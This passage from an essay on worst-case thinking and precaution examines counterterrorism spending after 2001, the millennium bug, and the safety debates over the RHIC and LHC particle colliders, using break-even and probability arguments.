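| Harvard, 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |

On the standard theory, people should pay roughly ten times as much to avoid a risk that is ten times as large. At Chicago, the average payment for the larger risk was 2.7 times as high with the plain description and 1.8 times as high with the gruesome one. At Harvard, it was 4.1 times and 1.2 times as high. As Sunstein predicted, the size of the risk made less difference with the gruesome description, but the difference between the two descriptions was not statistically significant at Chicago, and the Harvard groups had only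 13 to 20 students each.

The list of amounts may also have contributed, because the lowest option above zero was $25. If students had valued a life at $7 million, a figure that American agencies often use, they would have paid $7 to remove the smaller risk and $70 to remove the larger.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein also repeated the shock experiment in revised form and found no significant difference between what people would pay to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and what they would pay to avoid a certain one. In another experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee found that people preferred cash to a kiss from their favorite movie star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when the chance of getting either was only 1%. Richard Klein and colleagues did not find this effect when they repeated the experiment in many laboratories for their Many Labs 2 project (2018).

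There is stronger evidence that people are bad at distinguishing small probabilities, with or without strong emotion. In one study that Sunstein describes, people offered to pay the same average insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. That is enough to explain why people in a public debate might treat a 1% danger and a one-in-a-million danger alike, but it is less clear how much dread adds to the effect.

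### Driving instead of flying

People who overreact to one danger may expose themselves to another. After the attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is much more dangerous over the same distance. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths with those of earlier years and first estimated that about 350 extra people died in the last three months of 2001, more than the number aboard the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he estimated about 1,500 extra deaths in the first twelve months after the attacks.

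Jenny Su and colleagues challenged his explanation in 2009. They found that road deaths had increased in the Northeast rather than nationwide, and that more drivers there were also caught drunk or drugged. They blamed stress after the attacks. Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied in 2012 with an analysis of the regional differences. They found that people had driven more where there were more highways and cars, and that road deaths had risen along with the extra driving. Both explanations may be partly right, and either way the estimate depends on how many people would have died on the roads in an ordinary year.

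Some of these deaths may be due to security measures rather than fear. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, cite 2,300 extra road deaths by the end of 2003, which they attribute to a combination of fear of flying and the inconvenience of passenger screening. They separately estimate that road deaths among people who drive short trips to avoid airport delays cost $3 billion a year. At $7 million a life, that is more than 400 deaths a year.

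### How many attacks would justify the spending?

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, applied the break-even method to American homeland security as a whole. They estimate that by about 2010 the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before the 2001 attacks. Federal security spending accounted for $50 billion of the increase, intelligence for $15 billion, and state and city spending for $10 billion. They left out the wars, private spending and the time passengers lose in security lines.

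With C as the yearly cost and L as the loss from one attack, the break-even formula gives the number of attacks a year that would otherwise have to succeed, instead of a probability:

n = C / (rL).

In their 2014 article, they assume that older security measures and a more watchful public remove 45% of the danger and that the new spending removes another 50%. They think this is generous to the new spending, because agencies usually adopt the most cost-effective measures first.

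| Type of attack | Loss from one attack | Attacks a year needed to break even | Of these, stopped by the new spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 1,500 | 750 |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 | 150 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 | 15 |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 0.15 | 0.08 |
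| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.03 | 0.015 |

Their best-known figure, from 2011, is 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day. According to Nieman Watchdog, they modeled the attacks on the car bomb that failed to go off in Times Square in 2010, which they thought might have killed a dozen people and done $100 million of damage. The arithmetic gives 1,667 only if the new spending removes 45% of the danger, so that spending would have to stop 750 of the attacks. By 2014 they put the loss from a similar bomb at about $500 million, after seeing the hunt for the Boston bombers shut down much of the city. That change alone cuts the 1,667 figure by four-fifths.

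Even the smaller number is far higher than anything on record. In the twelve years after the attacks, 54 cases came to light in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States, and they killed 19 people. Officials sometimes hinted at plots they could not disclose, but when Dana Priest of the Washington Post asked them for examples, even in general terms, they gave none.

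Much of the early spending looks more reasonable given what officials believed at the time. Intelligence agencies thought that as many as 5,000 al Qaeda operatives might be in the country, and New York's mayor, Rudy Giuliani, later recalled expecting "dozens and dozens" of similar attacks. If they had been right, $75 billion a year would have been a bargain, since that level of spending breaks even at three such attacks every four years. The mistake was to keep spending as if those estimates still held.

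The Department of Homeland Security often scored possible targets by adding up to 80 points for their vulnerability and the consequences of an attack to up to 20 points for its likelihood. Under that system, a target with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences that nobody will ever attack gets a total of 80, and outranks a target with 50 that terrorists are certain to attack, which gets 70. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council found that none of the department's risk analysis methods were adequate for its decisions, except those for natural disasters.

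The New Republic's *Overblown*, a review of an earlier book by Mueller, reports his view that bureaucrats exaggerate the threat of terrorism so that nobody can blame them after another attack. Other dangers got less attention. Mueller and Stewart suggest that the department's preoccupation with terrorism may have made Hurricane Katrina more costly, and staff did leave the Hurricane Pam project for homeland security work.

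Mueller and Stewart consider some measures cost-effective, including reinforced cockpit doors. Under their method, the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget would be worth its cost if the bureau removed 90% of the danger from an attack like that of September 2001 once every sixty years.

Mueller and Stewart's argument is weakest for the attacks that would cause the largest losses. If there were a 3% chance each year of a nuclear bomb going off at Grand Central Station and the new spending halved it, that alone would justify the $75 billion. At Cheney's 1%, halving the chance would justify $25 billion. Mueller and Stewart think the chance is very small, but there is no record from which to estimate it. Their better answer is that most of the money goes to guarding against much smaller attacks, such as bombs set off by amateurs, and so can hardly come close to halving the danger of a nuclear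 one.

They also leave out what governments do after an attack. If the loss from another attack like that of 2001 included the cost of a war at Nordhaus's high estimate, it would total about $2.1 trillion, and the spending would break even at one such attack every fourteen years. Mueller and Stewart would reply that it is much cheaper not to overreact.

### Precaution and its limits

Sunstein objects more generally to strong forms of the precautionary principle, which call for strict regulation whenever there is a possible danger. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he argues that they forbid every option, including doing nothing, because each one carries possible dangers. For example, patients may die for lack of a new drug if a government delays it for testing, and utilities may burn more coal if it bans nuclear power.

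One of Sunstein's examples is a rule to cut the arsenic allowed in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. It would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year or more than a hundred. The expense could also cause deaths by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Researchers' estimates of how much spending leads to one death range from $7 million to $50 million, which would mean that the rule itself causes between 4 and 29 deaths a year. Sunstein does not vouch for these disputed figures, but he argues that someone who fears every possible harm has reason both to support the rule and to oppose it.

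Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act before they have decisive evidence of harm. Even in *Probability Neglect* he concedes that people who cannot assign probabilities "might do well to focus on the worst case", as under maximin. By 2007 he had developed this concession into what he calls the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which supports special precautions against catastrophe for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from an unlikely event can be. Politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs and much later benefits. And people cannot assign probabilities to some dangers, a condition known as Knightian uncertainty.

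Sunstein still wants regulators to consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it brings. This requirement is the main difference from Cheney's doctrine, and it would have counted heavily against invading Iraq. It also brings Sunstein close to Clarke, on the modest reading, because both want planners to give catastrophe extra attention without ignoring likelihood. Neither has a formula for how much extra attention to give, a question that returns in Sunstein's more recent work on AI.

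### Replies to the cost-benefit critics

Many scholars think ordinary people's fears are more sensible than Sunstein allows. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others argue that people have a "rival rationality", and care about whether they chose a risk, whether they can control it and whether it falls unfairly on some groups, as well as how many people it kills. Sunstein sees some truth in this, but doubts that it explains most of the disagreement between the public and experts.

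How people respond to a risk depends in large part on trust. The risk consultant Sandman and his colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which is imposed by others, with reactions to radon, which seeps naturally into basements. Outrage over nuclear waste affected how threatened people felt almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in the risk did. But a trusted, neutral source could reduce the fear considerably by comparing the danger with familiar ones. In late 2001 the people offering reassurance had just failed to prevent the worst terrorist attack in American history. Travelers had good reason to doubt official probabilities, and it was not obviously foolish to stay off planes for a few weeks while they learned more.

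If fear is itself a harm, measures that only calm people may be worth something. Zeckhauser and Sunstein compare airport screening to mounted police, whose hoofbeats at night reassure residents even though a squad car is better at catching criminals. Reassurance can justify a modest expense, but hardly $75 billion a year, and frequent color-coded alerts probably frightened people more than they calmed them.

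Another reply is that cost-benefit figures are much less reliable than they look. In *Cass Sunstein's Cost-Benefit Lite*, Sinden discusses Sunstein's own study of the arsenic rule, in which reasonable assumptions put the yearly benefits anywhere from $13 million, far below the rule's cost, to $3.4 billion, far above it. She admits that most legal standards are indeterminate too, but objects that a precise-looking number hides the choices behind it and favors whoever can afford the best-credentialed economist.

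The Iraq war supports her argument. Before the war, Steven Davis and colleagues compared an invasion with continued containment and found that the invasion would bring large net benefits. They forecast $125 billion in American and allied expenses and about 35,000 deaths over some thirty years. The economists Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec counted $268 billion in expenses and about 32,000 deaths by 2005, and found that the costs up to then were well above the benefits. Stern and Wiener note that neither study estimated how much the war itself might increase terrorism.

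Mueller and Stewart's method is less open to this criticism, because a break-even figure leaves readers to judge the most doubtful number, the likelihood of attack. Their conclusion about ordinary bombings also holds if their estimates are far off. Even if losses were five times as high as they assume, the new spending would have to stop thirty Boston-sized bombings a year to break even. But for nuclear attacks, a small change in the assumptions reverses the conclusion, so Sinden's warning fully applies. Her alternatives include "feasibility" standards, which require polluters to do as much as they reasonably can. Such a standard would limit security spending very little, because a government could always feasibly guard another building.

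Deterrence is the hardest benefit to measure. Security may discourage people from starting a plot, and nobody can count the attacks they would have made. The number of foiled plots is therefore a minimum estimate of the attacks prevented. But the new spending would have to stop 150 attacks like the one in Boston each year to justify the whole $75 billion, and about four or five cases a year came to light. For each known case, the spending would have to have prevented more than thirty others that nobody knew about.

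Terrorists deterred from one target may also choose another. When airports installed metal detectors, terrorists found other ways to strike planes. Stern and Wiener suggest that the Madrid and London bombers may have chosen trains because planes had become harder to attack. A precaution that only moves an attack elsewhere prevents less than it seems to. Deterrence is a more convincing justification for inexpensive measures against unusually destructive kinds of attack. A locked cockpit door, for example, costs so little that it would need to discourage very few hijackers to be worthwhile, though nobody can count how many it has discouraged.

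## The millennium bug

The millennium bug, or Y2K, also left people arguing over what a precaution had prevented, but on a much larger scale. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars preparing for computers to fail on 1 January 2000, and then very little went wrong.

The millennium bug arose because programmers in the 1960s and 1970s wrote years with two digits. Computer storage was expensive, and few of them expected their programs to last until 2000. A program that subtracts such dates goes wrong when the century changes. A child born in 1995 turns five in 2000, but 00 − 95 gives −95. In the lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) describes payroll software at a Berlin opera house that treated such children as 95 years old and denied their parents a family subsidy. Thomas, a software engineer, had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work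 on the bug. Sorting by date also fails, because 00 comes before 99. Some chips inside lifts, factory controls and medical equipment also kept dates, and often nobody knew which ones.

### What people feared and what they spent

The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded and the United Nations sponsored, listed the main fears in its final report. Payrolls and banks might stop working, electricity and telephones might fail, and faulty warning systems might lead armed forces to react by mistake. Frightened people might also empty the banks or hoard medicines. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a special committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, according to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. A Wall Street economist, Edward Yardeni, warned of famine in the United States.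 But in November 1999 the Economics and Statistics Administration, part of the U.S. Commerce Department, expected no lasting effect on the country's output.

Estimates of worldwide spending on the millennium bug range from about $200 billion, which covers only private organizations, to $500 billion. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) puts American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. British figures are less complete. The government budgeted £17 million for an awareness agency and £70 million to help smaller firms, but most of the cost fell on businesses and public bodies. Some analysts thought Britain had spent about as much per head as the United States, which would come to roughly $20 billion.

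Hundreds of computers did fail, mostly in small ways. Medicare was a day late in paying $50 million, about 900 families in a South Korean town lost their heating, and a video store in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a hundred-year rental. The worst known failure took longer to appear. A laboratory computer system used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further testing. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

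### The case that most of the money was wasted

The economist John Quiggin doubted the danger before the date arrived. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argues that most organizations should have chosen "fix on failure", repairing ordinary systems when they went wrong and preparing only the critical ones in advance. His main evidence is that places that did little came to no harm. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 20% of Italians thought the problem serious. A British task force advised travelers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, but both countries were fine. So were most of the small businesses and schools that had done nothing.

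Italy is a weaker comparison than it looks, because it did not ignore the bug. According to figures that Thomas quotes, it spent $97 per telephone line on the problem in 1999, about half the American figure of $195. The United States had started years earlier, so the gap over the whole period was surely wider. Across fifty countries, an index of spending adjusted for the number of automated systems ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, but no country suffered serious disruption.

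The late starters also had an advantage. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of computer code, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998, but automated tools brought it down to a few cents. Early starters had found out which kinds of equipment were dangerous, so others didn't have to test everything again. Quiggin replies that if waiting worked so well for Italy, Australia should have waited too. Waiting was a good choice for any one country, but if every country had waited, nobody would have built the tools.

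He also argues that the events of 1999 should have calmed people. Many organizations' financial year 2000 began during 1999, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all failures to come that year, which implies about twice as many in 2000. There were no reports of critical systems failing in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. But if two critical failures were expected in 2000, and so about one in 1999, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing none in 1999, assuming failures were independent. The lack of reported failures was therefore good evidence against dozens of critical failures in 2000, but only weak evidence against one or two. Calming people in 1999 could also have saved at most about a quarter of American spending, which the research firm IDC put at $34 billion that year out of a total of $134 billion.

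### What engineers found

Defenders of the spending point to faults that engineers found and repaired in time. The examples in the table come from Thomas.

| Who tested | What they found |
|---|---|
| Chrysler, at a car plant in 1997 | With the clocks set to 31 December 1999, the security system let nobody in or out |
| A Swedish nuclear utility, in 1998 | The reactor's computers did not recognize 1 January 2000 and shut down |
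| Visa | About 10% of card machines rejected cards that expired after 1999 |
| Britain's defense ministry | The Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired back at an attacker |
| Kraft, at its food factories | Of 832 industrial controllers, about 80 used dates and about 3 of those had faults |

These faults were real and some were dangerous, but they don't show that all the spending was justified. A reactor that shuts itself down has failed safely, and a locked gate would have held up a car plant for hours or days, not months. Defenders of the spending naturally remember the most alarming discoveries. The Kraft result is more informative because it also includes the controllers that worked. Fewer than one in 250 had a fault, but Kraft counted all of them as critical to food safety and couldn't have known which three to repair without checking.

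In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the ones built into other equipment, would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had lowered the estimate to 0.001%. A British government report had counted about 7 billion embedded systems worldwide. At the earlier rates, 140 to 210 million of them would have failed, and at the later rate about 70,000. Most of the frightening predictions about power and water depended on those chips, so that part of the alarm was greatly exaggerated, though officials learned this late, through testing.

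### Judging a precaution when nothing happens

A quiet New Year was likely whether the danger was real and the repairs worked or there had never been much danger. Suppose the chance of a quiet night was 80% in the first case and 95% in the second. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should then raise their estimate of the chance of a false alarm only from 50% to 54%.

Quiet in places that did not prepare is much better evidence of a false alarm. If a real danger would have left them only a 10% chance of escaping trouble, the same person should become about 90% confident that the alarm was false. But if those places had made repairs unnoticed or borrowed other people's, and so had a 50% chance of escaping, the figure is about 66%. Much of the argument therefore depends on how much work the supposedly idle countries did. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology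 Problem suspected that it had underestimated repairs abroad in the last two months of 1999.

Companies could have gathered better evidence by drawing random samples of their systems, running unrepaired copies with the clocks set forward, and recording how serious each failure was and how long it took to fix. Governments could have collected the results. Australia instead produced a 17-page report on an estimated A$12 billion of public and private spending, with no analysis of costs and benefits. In *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years, Quiggin finds almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question and says hardly anyone has changed their mind.

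Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that Congressman Stephen Horn thought private firms' spending proved the work was necessary, since boards of directors would never have let their companies squander hundreds of millions of dollars. But managers had reasons to overspend. Anyone who argued for waiting would get little credit for the savings and all the blame for a failure, which could also lead to a lawsuit, whereas too much caution probably would not. Umpleby describes a British project manager who privately expected small effects but kept quiet because he needed his superiors' support to get the changes made. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to buy replacements.

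The break-even formula is more useful here when applied to each part of the spending. Suppose unrepaired computers might have cost the United States $500 billion, about 5% of a year's output, and that $30 billion spent on critical systems would have removed 90% of that loss, and the other $70 billion the remaining 10%. The spending on critical systems breaks even if the chance of the disaster is about 7%. The rest costs $70 billion to save $50 billion, so it isn't worth it even if the disaster is certain. These figures are invented, but they show how the bug could have been a serious danger even if most of the spending was a waste.

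This favors Quiggin, but his exemption from "fix on failure" is too narrow. He exempts critical systems that must run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation. The Down's syndrome software did not have to run continuously, but it was dangerous because it kept producing believable wrong answers. Waiting for a failure is sensible only if somebody will notice the failure and can still undo the harm.

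### Furedi's critique

Furedi, a sociologist at the University of Kent, uses the millennium bug as his example of possibilistic thinking "running riot". He argues that people who keep asking what can possibly go wrong come to treat those possibilities as likely. Yardeni's famine fits this description, as do the American preachers who expected computer failures to bring on the Antichrist. Clarke avoids this mistake, and told the University of Chicago Press that worst cases probably won't happen. But he also describes worst-case thinking as emphasizing "consequences over probabilities", and a planner who followed only that advice could compare a famine with a late Medicare payment by severity but not by likelihood.

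Furedi also complains that ignorance becomes a reason to act. One leading computer scientist placed the bug's full impact in "the domain of unknown unknowns", and Furedi sees the same reasoning in Donald Rumsfeld's remark about Iraq that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The remark is true when nobody has looked, but not when people have searched where they would expect to find evidence, as engineers had with embedded chips by late 1999. Clarke's own examples mostly rest on knowledge. For example, he urges preparation for a flu pandemic because there have been pandemics before and "we know what they do."

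Furedi goes on to argue that if not knowing is enough to justify action, evidence loses its authority to intuition. The Senate committee's conclusion gives him some support. The committee reported that the projected chip failure rate had collapsed, yet still concluded that the consequences of inaction were "too dire to justify a lesser effort", without estimating what a lesser effort would have achieved. By contrast, the engineers who set clocks forward in factories imagined a failure and then tested whether it would happen, which is close to the disciplined imagination that Clarke asks for in *Possibilistic thinking*.

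Furedi thinks that constantly hearing about worst cases leaves people with a lasting feeling of insecurity and defenselessness, so terrorists can frighten them with very little effort. The millennium bug is weak evidence for this. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reported some stockpiling and at least one bank that ran out of cash for a day, but no real panic. Governments closed their Y2K programs within months, and Furedi offers no survey showing that the episode left people more fearful than before.

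### Schneier's version

Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, quotes Furedi and turns his cultural criticism into advice about decisions. Schneier complains that worst-case thinking considers only one side of a decision. His complaint applies well to the millennium bug, because repairs caused failures of their own. A botched fix stopped the Pentagon from processing satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. A badly installed replacement system left an Australian utility unable to send accurate bills, and the utility ran out of money and needed a government rescue. *Planning for the Worst, Bringing Out the Best?*, a study that tests Clarke's ideas on Y2K work at two American agencies, similarly finds that worst-case planning was thorough and helped explain complicated systems, but ignored what else the effort could have achieved.

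Schneier also says that worst-case thinking "substitutes imagination for thinking". That fairly describes the preachers, but at Chrysler imagination came before the analysis and gave the engineers something to test. Schneier would put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a change. This rule doesn't help much with the bug, because leaving the software alone would not have kept things as they were.

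Both critics are right about the strong reading of Clarke, but neither has much to say against the modest one.

### Did possibilistic thinking cause the spending?

Furedi shows that politicians, consultants and campaigners used similar language about the bug, terrorism and the environment, but he does not show that possibilistic thinking caused the spending on the bug. Managers' fear of lawsuits and suppliers' desire for sales could have led to the same spending. Officials also relied on probability estimates, such as the 2 to 3% failure rate for chips, and some of these estimates were badly wrong, as were some in the case for the Iraq war.

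According to Quiggin, alarm about the bug was largely confined to English-speaking countries, which he attributes to the quick exchange of news among them and their reliance on lawsuits to assign blame. If Furedi were right, continental Europe should have reacted strongly too, since he names the European Union among the institutions that adopted the precautionary principle. To make his case, Furedi would need to compare organizations that faced similar legal and commercial pressures but reasoned differently about risk, and see which of them spent more.

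## Particle colliders and the limits of worst-case planning

Engineers could look for the millennium bug by setting a computer's clock forward, but nobody could safely test whether a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Physicists instead looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally. Their dispute with their critics depended on when a planner may stop worrying about a catastrophe that somebody has imagined, a question Clarke leaves open.

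A collider drives two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together so that physicists can study what comes out. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. That July, Scientific American printed a letter about black holes at Brookhaven, and a London newspaper ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". The physicist Frank Wilczek called one such disaster "not plausible", but according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) his comments brought a surge of questions from the press. Brookhaven's director then asked Wilczek and three colleagues to review three feared disasters:

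- A black hole forms and swallows the planet.
- Empty space turns out not to be in its lowest-energy state. A collision tips it into a lower one, and the change spreads through the universe at the speed of light.
- A collision makes a "strangelet", a lump of hypothetical matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If it is long-lived and negatively charged, it attracts nuclei, absorbs them and grows until it has converted the whole Earth.

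### The argument from cosmic rays

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found all three scenarios "firmly excluded". They calculated that gravity in these collisions would be at most about 10^-22 times as strong as the nuclear force, far too weak to make a black hole.

They used cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding throughout the history of the universe, to estimate the risk that empty space would collapse. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated in 1983 that about 10^47 comparable collisions had occurred close enough for their effects to have reached us. If each had a probability p of causing the disaster, there should have been about 10^47 × p disasters by now. There have been none, so p is unlikely to be much above 10^-47. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, which puts the total risk below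 about 2 × 10^-36.

Strangelets were harder to rule out because nobody understood strange matter well enough. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough and have a negative charge, and a collision would have to be able to make one. The reviewers thought each of these unlikely. Physicists compared making a strangelet in such a hot collision to making an ice cube in a furnace. The reviewers also pointed to the Moon, where iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei in the surface about 10^28 times without destroying it.

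But collisions on the Moon differ from those in a collider. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, so whatever comes out keeps moving fast and may break up in the lunar soil. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out slowly enough to survive. The bound from the Moon's survival therefore depends on assumptions about how strangelets form. The table also includes a bound from Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rujula and Ulrich Heinz. They reasoned that strangelets made in space would end up in new stars and blow them up, yet astronomers see few exploding stars.

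| Evidence | Assumption | Highest chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron collisions at lower energies can make strangelets | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon | Only nuclei about as heavy as gold can, at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon | Iron can, but only at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon | Only nuclei about as heavy as gold can, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | Up to everyone |
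| Exploding stars | Strangelets last until a star forms | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

The exploding-star bound fails if a strangelet lasts long enough to start consuming the Earth but decays before it can become part of a star. Jaffe and colleagues thought such loopholes were contrived and complained that "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". Schneier makes much the same complaint about worst-case thinking in security.

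### Kent's objection

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought the bounds were too weak for what was at stake. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003), he multiplied them by the world's population, then about six billion, to get expected deaths like those in the table. The first version of the Brookhaven report had said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". By Kent's measure, that bound allows up to about 600,000 expected deaths.

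*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, by Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, concludes that RHIC is safe "beyond reasonable doubt". They also wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their bound allows a risk of up to 1 in 50 million for each ten-year run. Over 500 million years, or 50 million such runs, that allows up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

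Kent later guessed at how the Brookhaven reviewers had gone wrong. The assumption that gives a bound of 1 in 100,000 implies that if RHIC were likely to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 100,000 of them on the Moon, which could not have survived. But if RHIC had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of making one, cosmic rays would have made about one on the Moon on average, with a 37% chance of making none. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a large risk but hardly any evidence against a risk as small as 1 in 100,000.

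These figures are upper limits, not estimates. Kent stresses that they are consistent with no risk at all, and that if current theory is right the risk is exactly zero. He showed that the bounds alone could not justify the experiment, since nobody would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, but he did not show that RHIC could be expected to kill that many. De Rujula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population, but expected loss is calculated by multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill.

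After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers tightened their calculations by a factor of ten, removed the reassuring phrases and declined to say what risk was acceptable. They now based their confidence on theory. By Kent's account, the government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the original version of their review, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003, when the collider was already running.

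### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was meanwhile building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 17-mile ring for colliding protons and lead nuclei at much higher energies. By then the argument that colliders could not make black holes had weakened, because some new theories gave space extra dimensions, in which gravity might be strong enough at tiny distances for the LHC to make microscopic ones. In 2003 a CERN panel answered that these would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted but no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect.

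*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticizes physicists for replacing old safety arguments with new ones as theory changed. They could hardly have done otherwise, but the change does show that within a few years they needed a new argument to rule out a disaster that had been "firmly excluded" in 1999.

The next review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), began by comparing the number of collisions planned at the LHC with the number cosmic rays had already caused. About 10^17 proton collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy had already hit the Earth, so the equivalent of the whole LHC program had already taken place about 100,000 times on Earth, and about a billion times on the Sun.

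The reviewers then dealt with the difference in speed. Most black holes made this way would carry an electric charge, and the Earth would stop them even if they arrived fast. Neutral ones could pass through the Earth, but not through white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano calculated that if such black holes could destroy the Earth quickly, they would also have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be billions of years old. If they grew too slowly to destroy those stars, the Earth would reach its natural end before they could destroy it.

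Strangelets looked less likely too, because RHIC's results matched the furnace model and the LHC would be at least as hot. CERN announced that the LHC was "perfectly safe". Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, although Kent had asked for experts with no stake in the experiment.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

A scientific report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters when the reported probability is tiny. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the safety argument is sound. Then

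P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) its probability if the argument is flawed. A report estimates only P(X|A).

Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion, and one such argument in a thousand is flawed. Suppose also that a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001,

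or just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The result depends heavily on P(X|not A), which is the number that people know least about.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

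A reader who took the report at face value would have to believe that the danger is well below one in a million even if the report's argument is wrong. The report cannot justify that belief, because any justification would have to hold even if the report's own reasoning failed.

One flawed argument in a thousand is not a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if they all received the scrutiny of the leading ones. Physics may do better, but not every serious error leads to a retraction. They divide the possible errors into three kinds:

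- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.
- **Model:** the designers of a 1954 hydrogen bomb test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
- **Calculation:** the exploding-star argument takes about thirty steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, or 150,000 times the reported bound.

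RHIC's safety case contained an error. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe the Earth's survival even if such disasters were common. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. By the same reasoning, the years of safe running at both colliders add little to the case for safety.

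Uncertainty can lower a 40% risk estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any mistake means the danger is larger than estimated. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. If there is only a 10% chance that they are right to revise one in a billion to one in a million, the risk is still about one in ten million.

### What follows for running the machine

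Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With a population of 6.5 billion, the overall risk of disaster must therefore be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If only one argument in 10,000 of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word. The formula doesn't show, however, that the LHC was dangerous or that CERN should have abandoned it.

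Even if the safety case for strangelets contains a mistake, strange matter would be dangerous only if all four conditions held. If the mistake left each condition with an independent 10% chance of holding, the chance of disaster would be 0.01%, well within the limit. But if it came from a deep misunderstanding of nuclear matter that left each condition at 50%, the chance of disaster would be about 6%, far above the limit.

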